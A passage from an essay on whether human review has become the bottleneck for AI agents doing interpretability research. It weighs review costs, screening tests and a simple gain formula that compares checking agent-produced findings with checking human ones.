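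The first tests should be those that remove the most false findings per hour, provided they reject few true ones. It also makes sense for a person to glance at each claim before any slow test and drop those nobody needs. Reviewers can then reserve replication for findings that support important decisions, or for a random sample.

### Whether review is now the bottleneck

In the 2025 talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan, one of MechEvalAgent's creators, argued that agents could already run interpretability experiments and that the bottleneck had become reviewing and trusting them. Tan concluded that automation won't advance the field unless evaluation is at least partly automated too, but acknowledged that nobody knew how to evaluate the evaluating agent. Goodfire also found that human validation time increasingly limited its projects.

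Some evidence from 2026 supports this view. In a few weeks, Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents produced material for 45 papers and 8 experimental programs. Most of the review is still to be done. Assuming each item takes three working days, one person would need about 160 working days, or more than seven months, to review them all. At metered prices, the computing cost at least $15,000, or about $280 per item, while three days of review would cost $2,400 per item at $100 an hour.

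Gusev and Bernal Neira also cite a survey of 637 scientists. Among those whose work AI had sped up, 46% lost more than a quarter of the time they gained to checking its output. That is a substantial burden, but the other 54% lost a quarter or less, so for most of these scientists checking didn't come close to canceling the speedup.

Making research easier to produce could even reduce the amount of reliable knowledge. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models a journal editor who can see how ambitious a paper is but not how good it is. Ambition is a useful sign of quality as long as weaker researchers find ambitious work hard to imitate. As papers become easier to produce, more of these researchers can imitate it, and the editor directs reviewers to the best papers less efficiently. Reviewers then achieve less with their time and may volunteer less of it. In the model, easier production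 never reduces verified knowledge if the editor can see quality directly. This result is theoretical, but it gives another reason to run quick tests that reveal something about quality before a person starts reading.

Agents may also take over much of the reviewing. Agents found every error that Gusev and Bernal Neira knew of in their material before any person looked at it. But nobody independently reviewed the same work, so people might have found those errors too, or others that the agents missed. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats mathematics and computer science as partial exceptions to the validation bottleneck because computers can do much of the checking. Interpretability has only part of this advantage because programs can run an ablation but can't yet determine whether "name mover" is the right description of head 9.9.

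Review seems to be the main constraint on work that agents can already complete, which includes a good deal of routine interpretability, but there are other limits. Agents are improving quickly, but they still can't finish most of the longer tasks alone. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that the main bottleneck in alignment research is turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which ones matter. Faster review wouldn't help researchers choose better questions.

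### Holding people to the same standard

The formula so far is unfair to agents, because it assumes that human findings need no checking. Suppose they take the same r hours to check and a share h of them pass. Then

gain = q(H + r) / (hr)

If h is 0.8, the gain rises from 5.5 to 7.2, and the checking time at which delegation stops saving time rises from 12 hours to 24. If agents are right as often as people, q and h cancel out and the gain is (H + r)/r, which is always above 1. So when agents and people are held to the same standard, checking can cancel the speedup only if agents are wrong more often than people.

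The size of that difference is unclear. In Bai and colleagues' study, human-written projects passed an average of 78.9% of the checklist items, and the agents' work passed about 75% to 76%. But an output can pass most items and still reach a false conclusion, so these figures can't be used as values for h and q.

Reviewers also have good reason to spend more time on an agent's finding than on a person's. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that publishing relies on authors checking their own work before anyone else reviews it. A person who has spent 40 hours on a circuit has usually looked at the data and noticed some of the mistakes. If nobody has looked at the agent's data, the first human check only replaces the one an author would usually have done already.

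### Work that nobody would otherwise do

The formula also assumes that someone would otherwise have spent H hours on the finding. Nobody would label millions of features by hand, so delegating that work doesn't save those hours, and the benefit is the value of the labels. If a true finding is worth V hours of a researcher's time, checking is worthwhile when qV is greater than r.

An agent can make work practical that would otherwise take too long, but some work goes undone because its results aren't worth much, and checking those results can take more time than they are worth. If a true finding is worth five hours and 30% of the agent's findings are true, each finding has an expected value of 1.5 hours, less than the 2.2 hours it takes to check one. If a screen raises the share of true findings to 60%, the expected value rises to three hours and checking becomes worthwhile. A rough lead that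 takes five minutes to try may be worth trying even if the success rate is low.

People can also leave some findings unchecked. Goodfire observes that unreviewed software can make a project hard to work on, whereas unreviewed experiments don't stop anyone from continuing their own research. That is true only while nobody builds on the results. If other agents base ten more findings on an unchecked claim about head 9.9, someone will have to check that claim before relying on any of them.
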